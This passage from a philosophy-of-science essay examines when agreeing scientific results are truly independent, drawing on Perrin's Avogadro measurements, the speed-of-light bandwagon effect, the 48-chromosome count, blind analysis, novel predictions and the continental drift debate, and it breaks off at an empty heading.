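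His best-known experiments used Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of microscopic particles in a liquid. Perrin (1909), in *Mouvement brownien et réalité moléculaire*, argued that the jiggling continues without any cause outside the liquid, and explained it by the movement of molecules. He suspended tiny grains of gamboge, a yellow resin, in water and counted them at different heights. The grains thin out with height, as air does, but over a tiny fraction of the distance. The encyclopedia entry *Jean Baptiste Perrin* explains that he could compare the height at which the number of grains halves with the height at which the concentration of oxygen halves in the atmosphere, and so work out the mass of a grain relative to an oxygen molecule. In symbols,

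number at height h = number at the bottom × exp(−N m g h / RT)

where N is Avogadro's number, m is the mass of a grain less the mass of the water it displaces, g is the acceleration due to gravity, R is the gas constant and T is the temperature. Perrin and his students also followed single grains as they wandered, and got N from a formula of Einstein's:

mean squared displacement in time t = RTt / (3πηaN)

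where η is the viscosity of the water and a is the radius of a grain.

Both calculations need the radius, so a mistake in it would affect both, but by different amounts. The first method uses the mass of a grain, which grows with the cube of its radius. If Perrin had put the radius 10% too low, the first method would have made N about 37% too high and the second only about 11% too high, so the shared mistake would have shown up as a disagreement. He also relied on Stokes's formula for the drag on a small sphere, and critics questioned whether it held for his grains. According to the Einstein Papers' *Brownian Motion*, he then checked whether it did.

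In his book *Les Atomes* (1913), Perrin listed thirteen values of N, including these:

| Method | N, in units of 10^23 |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 6.2 |
| Distribution of grains by height | 6.83 |
| Displacement of grains | 6.88 |
| Rotation of grains | 6.5 |
| Scattering of light by a fluid near its critical point | 7.5 |
| Spectrum of radiation from a hot body | 6.4 |
| Electric charge on droplets in a gas | 6.8 |
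| Helium produced by radium | 6.4 |

A fault in Perrin's microscope could not have changed the amount of helium that radium gives off, and neither has much to do with the colour of a glowing furnace. Suppose, for illustration, that if molecules did not exist, each new kind of phenomenon would have a one in ten chance of giving a number in this narrow range. Even if the thirteen methods cover only five kinds of phenomenon, the chance that the last four would all agree with the first is one in 10,000.

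The same results can be independent enough to answer one question but not another. Perrin's four values for Avogadro's number (N) from Brownian motion were all 8 to 15% higher than the modern value of 6.02 × 10²³, so they probably shared some error. That error hardly matters for whether molecules exist, since one of this size cannot make imaginary molecules look real, but it would have mattered a great deal to anyone who wanted N to two decimal places.

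### What a hundredth result is worth

When results share only part of their error, statistics gives a way to count how many independent results they are worth. The average of n independent results, each with error variance σ², has an error variance of σ²/n. If instead the errors of every pair of results have a correlation of r, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Setting the two equal gives

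effective number of results = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Number of results | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

If the correlation between results, r, is only 0.1, a hundred results are worth about nine independent ones, and another nine hundred add less than one more. The effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is ten here. Condorcet's jury theorem, under which the majority of a large group can be almost certain to be right, covers the case where r is zero.

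A correlation of 0.1 between errors is easy to overlook. It means that 10% of the error variance comes from a common source, so the typical size of the shared error is about a third that of the total error. A slightly wrong reference standard could cause an error like this.

Adding a new method therefore helps more than repeating the same one. Suppose 100 results all come from one method, with r = 0.3. They are worth 3.3 independent results. If 50 came from that method and 50 from another with the same r but unrelated errors, the 100 would be worth 6.4. A field that has agreed on an agenda usually has a high r, because most of its members use the same approach. A large literature, like that of the candidate-gene studies in psychiatry, may then be worth only a handful of independent results.

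The formula's main weakness is that nobody knows r, because an error shared by all the results shifts them together and doesn't show up in the differences between them. The formula also assumes that every pair of results is equally correlated, which is rarely true. It is most useful for showing how quickly further repetition stops adding information.

### The speed of light, 1929 to 1957

Physicists' measurements of the speed of light show what happens when people overestimate the independence of evidence. The American physicist Raymond Birge spent decades searching the literature for the best values of the fundamental constants. Bokulich and Bocchi recount in *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'* that in 1929 he recommended 299,796 ± 4 kilometres per second, from an experiment that Albert Michelson had published in 1927. The modern value, 299,792.458, is within Birge's quoted error, but partly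 by luck, since he later found mistakes in Michelson's corrections.

New experiments then came out lower. Isaac (2022), in *Escape from Zanzibar*, gives the main results before and after the Second World War, in kilometres per second:

| Published | Investigators | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Michelson, Pease and Pearson | Rotating mirror | 299,774 ± 6 |
| 1937 | Anderson | Kerr cell | 299,771 ± 15 |
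| 1940 | Hüttel | Kerr cell | 299,771 ± 10 |
| 1941 | Anderson | Kerr cell | 299,776 ± 14 |
| 1947 | Essen | Radio waves in a metal cavity | 299,793 ± 9 |
| 1949 | Bergstrand | Kerr cell over several kilometres | 299,796 ± 2 |
| 1949 | Aslakson | Radar | 299,792.4 ± 2.4 |
| 1950 | Bergstrand | Improved version of his earlier method | 299,792.7 ± 0.25 |

(A Kerr cell is an electrically controlled shutter for light. Anderson and Hüttel used one to make a beam flicker rapidly, and a photocell then turned the light into an electrical signal, so that they could compare beams that had travelled different distances.)

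In 1941 Birge combined eight results, including some of these, and recommended a speed of light of 299,776 ± 4 km/s. Surveys over the next few years seemed to confirm his value. But post-war measurements clustered about four of his standard errors higher, and in 1957 an international radio union adopted 299,792.5 ± 0.4 km/s. Beauchemin and Staley (2026), in *Uncertainty*, note that the present value, fixed by definition in 1983, is based on a 1972 measurement with an error of about one metre per second.

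Taken singly, the pre-war results were not terrible. Anderson's two values were below the modern one by 1.4 and 1.2 times their quoted errors, and Hüttel's was below it by 2.1 times, which sometimes happens by chance. But the weighted average of the four pre-war values in the table is 299,773.3, with an error of only 4.6 if their errors are independent, and that is more than four standard errors from the true value. Averaging reduces only the errors that results do not share. The low values shared most of theirs, so the average was no more accurate than a single good experiment, although its quoted error made it look much more accurate.

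Birge did more than collate the results. According to Isaac, he had already suggested 299,776 ± 4 in 1934, based partly on preliminary data from the rotating-mirror experiment. He also produced that experiment's error of ± 6 by separating "good" observations from "bad" ones. The experimenters had reported an average deviation of 11. If Birge had used the spread of all the data, about 13, the modern value would have been less than 1.5 standard deviations away, and nobody would have found the discrepancy shocking.

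The correction came largely from people who were trying to measure something else. During the war, the engineers of Oboe, a British radar system for guiding bombers, found that the official speed of light gave wrong distances, and that a higher figure removed most of the discrepancy. Carl Aslakson found the same problem when he compared distances from Shoran, an American radar system, with ground surveys. He first looked for faults in the devices and the calculations. As a last resort, he worked out what speed would make the distances fit, and got 299,792.4 km/s. He then learned that Mary Jane Camplair of the Army Map Service had already analysed the same discrepancy, and her correction implied 299,792.3 km/s.

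Isaac concludes that precision breaks false agreements, because Shoran's repeated measurements matched each other too closely for anyone to dismiss their gap from the accepted value. That seems right about Shoran, but the rotating-mirror experiment had also impressed Birge with its precision, and it helped to start the false agreement. The radar work also had the advantage that a wrong speed of light gave wrong positions for aircraft and survey points, and the ground distances could not be adjusted to fit the accepted value.

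### "Then he stops!"

In 1957 Birge looked back on the eight results he had combined, which six investigators had obtained using four quite different methods. The results agreed about twice as well as their quoted errors suggested they would. Every method has its own systematic errors, but it was hard to believe that the errors of all four methods would be in the same direction and about the same size.

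Birge's explanation is that a delicate experiment has many faults at first and gives results far from the accepted value. The investigator looks for faults until the result is close to that value, and then stops looking. Bokulich and Bocchi trace this explanation to a conversation Birge had with his colleague Ernest Lawrence.

A made-up example shows how this works when everybody is honest. Suppose the true speed ends in 792 and the accepted one in 776, and a new apparatus has two faults, one that lowers the reading by 30 and one that lowers it by 16. The first reading, 746, is clearly wrong, so the investigator looks for a cause, finds the larger fault and removes it. The reading is now 776, which matches the accepted value, and there seems to be nothing left to explain. The correction was justified, but the smaller fault is still there. If the reading had gone to 792, the investigator would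 probably have kept looking for faults.

This tendency of new results to agree with the accepted value more closely than their errors would allow is usually called the bandwagon effect. It can make results from methods that share no equipment depend on each other, because the people who use those methods have all read the same literature. Bergstrand's results strengthen the case that this happened. He also used a Kerr cell, though over a much longer path, and got a high value, so using the device did not inevitably produce a low one.

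Checking a surprising result is sensible and often uncovers a real mistake. Einstein's early estimate of Avogadro's number from the viscosity of sugar solutions was about a third of the right value. In 1911, after experiments in Perrin's laboratory disagreed with the formula behind the estimate, one of Einstein's collaborators found an error in the derivation. The Einstein Papers' *Dissertation on Molecular Dimensions* reports that the corrected calculation gave 6.56 × 10^23, close to the values from kinetic theory and radiation. The corrected formula was right, and anyone could check the algebra. But an equally bad mistake that gave 6.5 × 10^23 would have been much more likely to go unnoticed.

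### A test for agreement that is too close

Birge's observation suggests a test. If several results have independent errors of the quoted size, they should differ from each other by a predictable amount. The Birge ratio compares the scatter one sees with the scatter one should expect:

Birge ratio = √[ Σ (result − weighted average)² / (quoted error)² ÷ (n − 1) ]

Good error estimates and independent results would produce a ratio near 1. Physicists watch for ratios above 1, which mean the results disagree too much. Europhysics News (1987) reports a ratio of 1.89 for the 35 observations in the first round of the 1986 revision of the constants, and the final round kept only 22. A ratio far below 1 is easier to accept, because it looks like a sign of careful work.

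If we treat the quoted errors as standard errors, the terms in the sum for the four pre-war values in the table above are 0.014, 0.024, 0.053 and 0.037, which add up to 0.127. Dividing by 3 and taking the square root gives a ratio of 0.21, so the results scatter about one fifth as much as expected from their quoted errors. Independent results would agree this closely only about 1% of the time.

Taken at face value, the ratio also gives an estimate of the correlation. If the quoted errors are correct in total but the results share a fraction r of the variance, the expected square of the ratio is roughly 1 − r. Here the square is 0.04, which implies that r is about 0.96 and that the four results are equivalent to barely more than one independent result. An estimate from four values is very loose, but this one is far below four independent results.

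The test has serious limits, though, and the figure of 1% overstates the case:

- The values from 1937 and 1940 are not the ones their authors published. Anderson first reported 299,764 and Hüttel 299,768, and Birge suggested the correction for the behaviour of light in air that moved both to 299,771. With the published values the ratio is 0.46, which chance alone would produce about 11% of the time. The correction was physically sound, but it shows how much of the closeness arrived afterwards.
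- Investigators who overstate their errors also produce a low ratio, and that is harmless. Anderson may simply have been cautious.
- Anderson appears twice, and three of the four results come from Kerr cells, so nobody should have expected full independence.
- People look at this case because they know how it ended. Among hundreds of sets of measurements, several would have a ratio this low by accident.

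The test can raise suspicion of a shared error, but a normal ratio doesn't rule one out. If every laboratory uses the same wrong reference standard and leaves that error out of its quoted uncertainty, the results will scatter around the wrong value by as much as the quoted uncertainties predict.

### How common is the problem?

Henrion and Fischhoff (*Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, 1986) reviewed the history of the fundamental constants and found that reported uncertainties were consistently too small. They counted how often later results fell outside the 98% ranges given by earlier ones, which should happen 2% of the time. According to the blog Overcoming Bias, it happened 7% of the time among 306 estimates of particle properties, and between 7% and 57% of the time in seven smaller sets, with a median of 14%.

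An investigator can underestimate an error without following anyone else, but Henrion and Fischhoff describe two episodes in which results also went wrong together. Robert Millikan's 1912 oil-drop experiment gave a value for the charge of the electron that was off by 0.6%, or three standard deviations, because he used a faulty value for the viscosity of air. Other laboratories could have repeated his experiment and inherited the same error. A different technique, X-ray diffraction, exposed it about 15 years later. The second episode involves a parameter that describes a slight asymmetry between matter and antimatter. Six measurements made before 1973 agreed reasonably well, but later, more accurate ones differed from their average by about seven standard deviations. When Henrion and Fischhoff wrote, nobody had found an explanation for the gap in the experiments themselves.

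In a much larger survey, *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, nuclear and particle physics, and tests in which many laboratories measure the same sample. In physics, two results were more likely to agree if they were published close together in time, as a bandwagon effect would produce. He saw no such pattern in medicine. He points out that shared methods could explain the physics result just as well as researchers' expectations could.

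The tests between laboratories come closest to a controlled comparison, because the participants don't know the expected value or each other's results. In these tests, 35% of pairs disagreed by more than two standard errors, compared with 16% in nuclear and particle physics. About 5% would disagree by that much if the quoted errors were right and followed a normal distribution. Part of the gap between the fields must come from the kinds of measurement involved, such as traces of contamination in food, which pose their own difficulties. Still, the gap is some evidence that knowing the expected value makes results look more consistent.

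None of this makes physics unreliable. The Particle Data Group, which compiles the standard tables of particle properties, says its plots of past values mostly show a dull progression towards greater precision around values consistent with the first ones. *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* (2016), which quotes the remark, disagrees that the progression is dull, but measurements that zigzag within a narrowing range are still making progress. Even in the speed-of-light episode, the error was about 0.006%. These cases cast more doubt on the error bars than on the values, since a field can be nearly right about a value and still be far too sure of its last few digits.

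### Forty-eight chromosomes

Expectation can affect counts of whole objects as well as the fine decimals of a measurement. From 1923 to 1956, biologists believed that human cells have 48 chromosomes rather than 46.

The American zoologist Theophilus Painter concluded in 1923 that humans have 48 chromosomes, after studying sections of testicle under a microscope. The chromosomes overlapped, which made them difficult to count, and two years earlier he had reported finding 46 in his clearest cells. Researchers in different countries then counted 48 as well. Their agreement looked like replication, but they used similar preparations, in which an overlapping chromosome could be counted as one or two, and they knew what total to expect.

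Tjio and Levan, in *The Chromosome Number of Man*, described the technique that settled how many chromosomes human cells have. Working in Lund, Sweden, with lung cells from four human embryos, they used the drug colchicine to catch many cells dividing, briefly swelled the cells in a dilute solution to spread the chromosomes, and gently squashed the cells flat. Of the 265 cells they counted, all but four had 46 chromosomes.

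Their paper also contains good evidence of how the wrong number had lasted. Another group in Sweden had studied liver cells from human embryos the previous spring and repeatedly counted 46 chromosomes, but put the study aside because they could not find "all the 48". Tjio and Levan thought that many published photographs, including an excellent one in a 1953 book, fitted 46 better than 48. Levan had recently found a cell with 48 in an old tissue culture and had naturally assumed it was normal.

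The liver researchers behaved much like Birge's investigator. They would have taken a count of 48 as a sign that their method worked, but they counted 46 and concluded that something was wrong with it. They never published their results, so an outsider reading the literature in 1955 would have seen fewer exceptions than researchers had actually found.

Tjio and Levan had to use judgment too. They ignored cells with fewer than 46 chromosomes because these seemed damaged, and they suggested that a count of 47 or 48 might come from stray chromosomes pressed in from a neighbouring cell. Someone who expected 48 could have used the same reasoning to discard every cell with 46 as damaged. Their count deserves more trust because the new preparations left far less room for interpretation, and because they had expected 48 themselves, so any bias from that expectation worked against their result. They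 declined to state a number for the whole species until someone had counted the chromosomes in the cells that produce sperm. Charles Ford and John Hamerton did so later in 1956 and confirmed 46.

### Does varied evidence always confirm more?

In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann argued that two positive reports from a single instrument can sometimes support a hypothesis better than one positive report from each of two independent instruments. Their argument challenges scientists' long-standing assumption that, other things being equal, varied evidence supports a claim better than repetition does.

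Their reasoning is easiest to follow in a simple version of their model. An instrument is either reliable, in which case it always reports the truth, or unreliable, in which case it answers at random and says yes with probability a. Call the probability that it is reliable ρ. The likelihood ratios for two positive reports are then

one instrument twice: 1 + ρ / [(1 − ρ)a²]

two independent instruments: (1 + ρ / [(1 − ρ)a])²

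If ρ is 0.1 and a is 0.2, the single instrument gives a ratio of 3.8 and the two instruments give 2.4. The single instrument does better because one that answered at random would rarely give two positive results, so the second positive result is good evidence that the instrument works. When the instruments are more trustworthy at the start, two do better than one. With ρ at 0.5, two instruments give a ratio of 36 and one gives 26.

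In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (2013), François Claveau objected to the assumption that unreliable instruments answer at random. They seldom do, because they are usually biased and give the same answer every time. Repeating a measurement then provides no information about whether the instrument works. In the example, if an unreliable instrument either always reports yes (with probability 0.2) or never does, two reports from one instrument give a ratio of only 1.6, while two independent instruments still give 2.4. Varied evidence is again stronger, and this holds for every value of ρ and a between 0 and 1.

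But Claveau also found that, once independence comes in degrees, more of it does not always mean stronger support. Two laboratories with the same training, for example, might be either both competent or both incompetent, but make unrelated mistakes if they are incompetent. Their agreement gives a ratio of 3.8, compared with 2.4 for fully independent sources, because unrelated mistakes would rarely coincide, so agreement is evidence that the training was good. Agreement provides weaker support when sources share a direction of error. The cases in this section look much more like Claveau's biased instruments than his random ones, since a wrong viscosity or a known target shifts everyone's results in the same direction.

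Jonah Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), argues that a new result adds useful variety if it could rule out a rival explanation of the agreement so far, and he gives up trying to define variety by independence in general. Whether two methods are different enough therefore depends on which rival explanation is being tested. In 1940, a physicist who suspected a fault in the rotating mirror could learn a lot from a Kerr cell, but one who suspected that everyone was stopping at the accepted value could learn almost nothing from it, because Anderson and Hüttel, who used Kerr cells, knew that value too. The radar surveys ruled out this second explanation.

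This seems the most useful of the three positions for judging an actual consensus. One can name a specific suspicion and check it, rather than ask the vague question of whether two methods are independent. However, this approach misses any problem that nobody has thought to suspect.

### Hiding the answer

If investigators drift towards the accepted value because they can see how close their result is to it, the obvious remedy is to hide the result until they have finished the analysis. In a blind analysis, someone adds a secret number to the data, or alters them in some other way that can be undone, before the investigators begin. The investigators look for faults, make corrections and decide when the analysis is finished without knowing whether a correction has moved the result towards the accepted value or away from it. Then they undo the alteration and publish whatever result they get.

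Isaac describes an elaborate example from Fermilab's Muon g−2 experiment, which measures the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. An outsider slightly changed the rate of the clock that timed the data and kept the change secret. Six groups then analysed the data separately, each with its own additional hidden offset, so they could not compare answers while they worked. They removed those offsets once every group had finalised its result, and corrected the clock only after they had compared the results and decided to publish. The 2021 result differed from the theoretical prediction by 4.2 standard deviations. Nobody could reasonably say that the groups had steered towards the prediction or the discrepancy.

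Blinding often takes little effort. In the 1930s a laboratory could have mixed slides of human cells with slides from other mammals, covered the labels and asked someone to count the chromosomes. At LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, a few people went further and secretly planted false signals to see whether their colleagues would find them.

Blinding protects only against errors that depend on knowing the answer. If Millikan had blinded his analysis, he would still have used the wrong viscosity of air. Blinding also doesn't correct errors in whatever the measurement is compared with. In 2025 theorists revised their prediction for the muon, and most of the discrepancy went away although the measurement stood. So an outsider judging a set of agreeing results should ask what the methods had in common and whether the investigators knew which answer to expect. Papers usually contain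 enough detail to answer the first question. The second is harder to answer for older work, and if nobody blinded the analysis, it is safest to assume that the investigators knew.

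## How much do successful predictions show?

Theorists who know the answer in advance can adjust their work to reach it, just as experimenters can. If a theory doesn't fit the data, its author can keep adding assumptions and may eventually make even a false theory fit. A novel prediction rules this out, because the author did not use the predicted result to build the theory.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* explains that early writers reserved "prediction" for results that nobody had verified when the theory was built, and called a fit to known results an "accommodation". According to the survey *State of the field*, philosophers now mostly ask whether the theorist used a result to build the theory, not whether anyone already knew it. For example, Newton knew about the tides but did not use them to build his theory of gravity, so they count as a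 novel success.

The likelihood ratio shows why novelty matters. Suppose a theory has so many adjustable parts that its author could make it fit ten known measurements with probability 0.9 even if it were false. The fit then has a ratio of at most about 1.1 and is almost no evidence for the theory. If the same theory, with no further adjustment, correctly predicts an eleventh measurement, which a false theory would do only one time in 20, the ratio for that result is close to 20.

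If a result came after a theory, nobody adjusted the theory to fit it. Outsiders can often find out which came first, but they can rarely analyze a theory well enough to see whether it has anything to adjust. One objection is that the logical relation between a theory and a result is the same whichever came first. That is fair for someone who can see that the theory has nothing to adjust, since an old result then counts for as much as a new one.

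How strongly a novel prediction supports a theory also depends on how likely a false theory was to get it right. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams used Newton's theory and the irregular motion of Uranus to predict the position of an unknown planet, and astronomers found Neptune about one degree from Le Verrier's position. Alai, in *Second-Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science*, puts the chance of coming that close by luck at 2 in 360, or 1 in 180. He concludes that the hypotheses behind the prediction were true with probability 1 − 1/180.

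He mistakes the one-in-180 chance that a false theory would have succeeded for the chance that a successful theory is false. If Newton's theory had started with a 50% chance of being true, predicting Neptune would have raised its probability to about 99.4%, but a theory that started with one chance in a thousand would have reached only about 15%. Alai replies that scientists have reliable ways of looking for true hypotheses, which amounts to saying that their theories seldom start with such a low probability.

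Failed predictions count too. Le Verrier later attributed a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit to another unseen planet, Vulcan, which does not exist. A vague prediction is weak evidence even when it comes true. In 1950 the writer Immanuel Velikovsky claimed that Venus had come out of Jupiter as a comet, had nearly hit the earth a few thousand years ago, and must still be hot. The surface of Venus is very hot, which most scientists did not expect at the time. But Vickers notes in *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism* that anything above about 50°C would have counted as a success.

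### Progressive and degenerating programmes

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos applied this idea to whole research programmes around 1970. He defined a programme as a series of theories built around a "hard core" of assumptions that its researchers refuse to give up. When an observation goes against the programme, they change lesser assumptions, which he called the "protective belt". The core of Newton's programme was his laws of motion and gravity. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept the laws and proposed that there was another planet.

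Lakatos called a programme progressive if such changes lead to new predictions and some of these come true. The change to the list of planets was progressive because anybody with a good telescope could look for Neptune. A programme degenerates if its members only explain away failures after the event. If astronomers had blamed Uranus's behaviour on a force that affected nothing else, the sums would have worked just as well, but astronomers would have had no new prediction to test.

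Lakatos's followers held that only novel predictions support a theory. *State of the field* reports that most later defenders of prediction make the weaker claim that known results give some support and novel ones give more. The weaker claim seems right, since known results can give a good deal of support to a theory with few adjustable parts.

A greater difficulty for Lakatos is that he set no time limit. He accepted that a degenerating programme can recover and that a scientist may reasonably stay with it, so a field can't use his contrast to decide when to drop a rival. The contrast does describe how well a programme has done recently, which is useful in geology, where researchers reached two opposite agreements within about fifty years.

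### The rejection of continental drift

The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* sets out his evidence. The coasts of South America and Africa match, and so do long sequences of their rocks. The two continents shared many plants and animals in the Palaeozoic era, but far fewer after the Cretaceous period. About 300 million years ago, ice covered parts of South Africa, Argentina, Brazil, India and Australia. If these places had been where they are now, an ice sheet would have covered much of the southern hemisphere while the north was tropical.

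This evidence was varied, but Wegener had built his theory to explain it. Other geologists explained the shared fossils by land bridges that had later sunk beneath the ocean. Oreskes points out in *Continental Drift* that this explanation already faced a serious objection, because gravity surveys had shown that continents float on denser material and so cannot simply sink. Wegener's theory kept the old connections between continents without requiring any land to sink.

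Oreskes describes the American reaction to continental drift as vitriolic and the European one as more favourable. She says the usual explanation for the rejection, that nobody could say what moved the continents, is false. Critics were right that the forces Wegener suggested were far too weak, but geologists debated several better mechanisms. Arthur Holmes in Britain argued that heat from radioactivity drives slow currents in the rock beneath the crust, which carry the continents along. Many geologists thought he had found the cause, and his account is close to the modern one, but American opposition did not soften.

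She gives three other grounds for it:

- American geologists believed in keeping several hypotheses in play and weighing observations between them. Wegener seemed to have started with a theory and gone looking for support.
- Two American surveyors, John Hayford and William Bowie, had assumed that mountains float because the rock beneath them is less dense, and had predicted the effects across the United States very precisely. Drift would squeeze the crust and make it thicker in places, which did not fit their model.
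- Geologists interpreted the past by analogy with the present, and inferred ancient climates from fossils in this way. If continents had moved, fossils from tropical latitudes might not look tropical, and the method seemed to be at risk.

Only the second of these is an argument from evidence. The first should have led Americans to keep drift as one of their hypotheses. NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* adds that few North American geologists worked in the southern hemisphere, so they were not asking the questions that drift answered. This simpler reason may explain as much as their philosophy of science does.

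In 1933 Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis proposed that narrow strips of land, like the isthmus of Panama, had joined the continents from time to time and then subsided. Oreskes notes that the only evidence for these strips was the fossils they were meant to explain. In Lakatos's terms the proposal was a degenerating move, but it was widely popular and largely ended the American debate. Drift theory was doing little better at producing new predictions. Wegener expected the continents to be still moving, and *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate* (Pellegrini, 2019) lists among Wegener's evidence Danish measurements that showed Greenland shifting west. But this apparent success was a measuring error. The measurements implied a speed of ten metres a year or more, over a hundred times faster than continents move.

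The rejection was never complete. Oreskes, in *The Rejection of Continental Drift*, describes American earth scientists as united against the theory, although Reginald Daly at Harvard defended it throughout. Holmes supported it in Britain, and Alexander du Toit in South Africa published a long survey of the geological evidence for it in 1937. In 1943 the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson wrote that almost all palaeontologists thought their data opposed drift (quoted in The Generalist Academy's *Science wars*, 2019). A year later Willis called the theory a fairytale (quoted as an epigraph in O'Hara's *Continental Drift*, 2018).

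In 1940, geologists had good reason to doubt continental drift, because its only apparent novel success, in Greenland, was doubtful. But the American consensus that drift was false was premature, because geologists' own explanation of the shared fossils had no independent support and they had no good explanation of the ice.

### Magnetic stripes and backward earthquakes

The first new evidence came from magnetism. When lava cools, it keeps a weak record of the direction of the earth's magnetic field. In the 1950s physicists with more sensitive instruments used these records from different continents to work out where the magnetic pole had been. P. M. S. Blackett's group in London concluded that India had moved 7,000 kilometres north in 80 million years. S. K. Runcorn's group in Newcastle suspected at first that the pole had moved and the continents had stayed put. Runcorn changed his mind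 after rocks from Europe and North America gave two different paths for the pole, which matched only if the two continents had once been joined.

Most geologists were not persuaded by the magnetic evidence for continental drift. *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* gives two explanations from historians: few geologists understood the magnetic methods, and the specialists disagreed among themselves, so other geologists waited.

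Meanwhile, surveys of the ocean floor had traced a chain of ridges 60,000 kilometres long and found no sediment older than the middle of the Cretaceous. The American geologist Harry Hess suggested in 1960 that new sea floor forms at the ridges and moves away on both sides, carrying the continents with it. Geophysicists also knew by then that the earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, and that the sea floor has parallel stripes of normal and reversed magnetism.

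Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews put these ideas together in 1963. Rock that forms at a ridge is magnetised in the direction of Earth's field at the time, then splits and moves away on both sides. After a reversal, new rock is magnetised in the opposite direction. The stripes on one side of a ridge should therefore mirror those on the other, and their widths should be proportional to the lengths of the intervals between reversals. If each side moves four centimetres a year, a reversal 700,000 years ago should appear 28 kilometres from the ridge on both sides. The Canadian geologist Lawrence Morley had the same idea independently, but two journals rejected his paper.

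The stripes were already known, but their symmetry was a novel prediction. Walter Pitman, at the Lamont Observatory in New York, analysed several magnetic profiles across the Pacific-Antarctic Ridge. One, Eltanin-19, was almost perfectly symmetrical, and it overwhelmed the audience at a meeting of the American Geophysical Union in April 1966. One symmetrical profile out of several might have been luck, but researchers soon found the same sequence of stripes at other ridges, and it matched the dates of reversals in lava on land.

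The other test involved earthquakes. Long fractures cut across the ridges, and the ridge seems to jump sideways at each one. The natural explanation was that a fault had broken a continuous ridge and pushed the pieces apart. In 1965 the Canadian geophysicist J. Tuzo Wilson pointed out that, if the sea floor spreads, the slip should be in the opposite direction. If a ridge runs north and its northern piece lies east of its southern piece, a fault that had pushed them apart would be slipping east on its northern side. But if both pieces are producing new floor, then between them the floor north of the fracture moves west, away from the northern piece, and the floor south of it moves east. Wilson called these fractures transform faults. Lynn Sykes, also at Lamont, worked out the direction of slip from seismograph records of earthquakes and reported in November 1966 that it matched Wilson's prediction.

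Opinion then changed fast. Ursula Marvin, a historian of the episode, wrote that most American scientists still believed in stable continents until the winter of 1966, and that by the spring of 1967 the reaction against that view was well under way. In 1967 and 1968 three researchers described the earth's surface as a set of rigid plates, which gave the theory its name. *The "revolution" of Plate Tectonics* (2013) dates the end of the old view to 1968. Gould, in *The Validation of Continental Drift*, recalls a professor who changed his mind within two years and happily spent the rest of his career redoing his life's work.

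Marvin compared the speed of the change to people jumping on a bandwagon, and thought that geologists had set aside some difficult cases. Pellegrini also objects to accounts in which irrefutable evidence ended the dispute by itself. He argues that believers in fixed and moving continents had read the evidence differently since at least 1596, when the geographer Abraham Ortelius wrote that earthquakes and flooding had torn America away from Europe and Africa. He has a point, since Runcorn's results had favored moving continents in the 1950s without persuading many people. But a change of intellectual fashion doesn't explain why opinion turned within months of two tests that could have failed. Loyalty to the theory didn't produce the results either, since Lamont's director, Maurice Ewing, opposed drift.

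### Does the rejection of drift refute the 95% rule?

Vickers's rule is that no claim accepted as fact by 95% of a large, diverse scientific community has ever been overturned. The agreement on fixed continents is an apparent counterexample. According to Branch's (2024) review of *Identifying Future-Proof Science*, Vickers replies that fewer than 95% of the relevant scientists would have called the permanence of continents an established fact, and that the community was not diverse enough.

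The first half of the reply is convincing for the world as a whole, given the support for drift in Europe and South Africa, although no one surveyed geologists' opinions. It's less clear for the United States, where agreement may well have been above 95%. But American geologists were not an international community, and their lack of diversity was clearly relevant because most had not seen the southern rocks and they shared a particular model of how mountains float. Vickers can therefore explain why their lack of diversity mattered, but he could not explain why it would matter that Victorian physicists were men.

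The case does show that it can be hard to decide which scientists are relevant when applying the rule. In 1943 Simpson complained that people with no special competence in palaeontology were rejecting the almost unanimous verdict of those who had it. A poll of only palaeontologists might have found the required 95% agreement. But Simpson specialised in fossil mammals, most of which lived after South America and Africa had separated, so they could hardly show whether the two continents had once been joined.

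### Meckel's gill slits

Successful predictions would be a nearly perfect marker if false theories never made them. But in *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism*, Vickers lists twenty false or rejected theories that did. One is the Titius–Bode law of 1764, a formula for the distances of the planets from the sun. If the earth's distance is 10, the others are

distance = 4 + 3 × 2ⁿ

with n equal to 0 for Venus, 1 for the earth and so on outwards. The formula put the next planet beyond Saturn at 196, and in 1781 William Herschel discovered Uranus at 192. The one after that should have been at 388, but Neptune is at 301.

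A more troubling case is the German anatomist J. F. Meckel's suggestion in 1811 that human embryos have gills at an early stage. Vickers reconstructs the reasoning in *Contemporary Scientific Realism and the 1811 Gill Slit Prediction*. Meckel and his circle believed that all animals form a single series from lower to higher, with humans at the top, and that a single force drives all development towards the human form. On this view, every animal starts at the same point and goes through the same stages, but lower animals stop sooner. A human embryo must therefore pass through the stage at which fish stop, and should have gills then. In 1825 Heinrich Rathke discovered gill slits in pig and chick embryos, and two years later he, Karl Ernst von Baer and others saw them in human embryos.

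Biologists now reject all of those assumptions. Vickers replies that the prediction was less impressive than it sounds. Meckel introduced it with "perhaps". He also knew that tadpoles have gills before they turn into frogs, and that the human heart closely resembles a fish's at one stage, so he could have guessed at gills without any theory. Vickers gives the theory a starting probability of 0.4, and puts the probability of gill slits at 0.8 if the theory is true and 0.5 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is only 1.6, so finding the slits raises the theory's probability from 0.4 to 0.52.

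Vickers admits that the figure of 0.5 is a guess, but the probability stays modest for any similar number. Even with 0.2, it would rise only to about 0.73. The prediction was also not quite right. Human embryos have folds and grooves in the neck that look like a fish's gill slits, but these develop into parts of the jaw, ear and throat and never work as gills.

### Sommerfeld's formula

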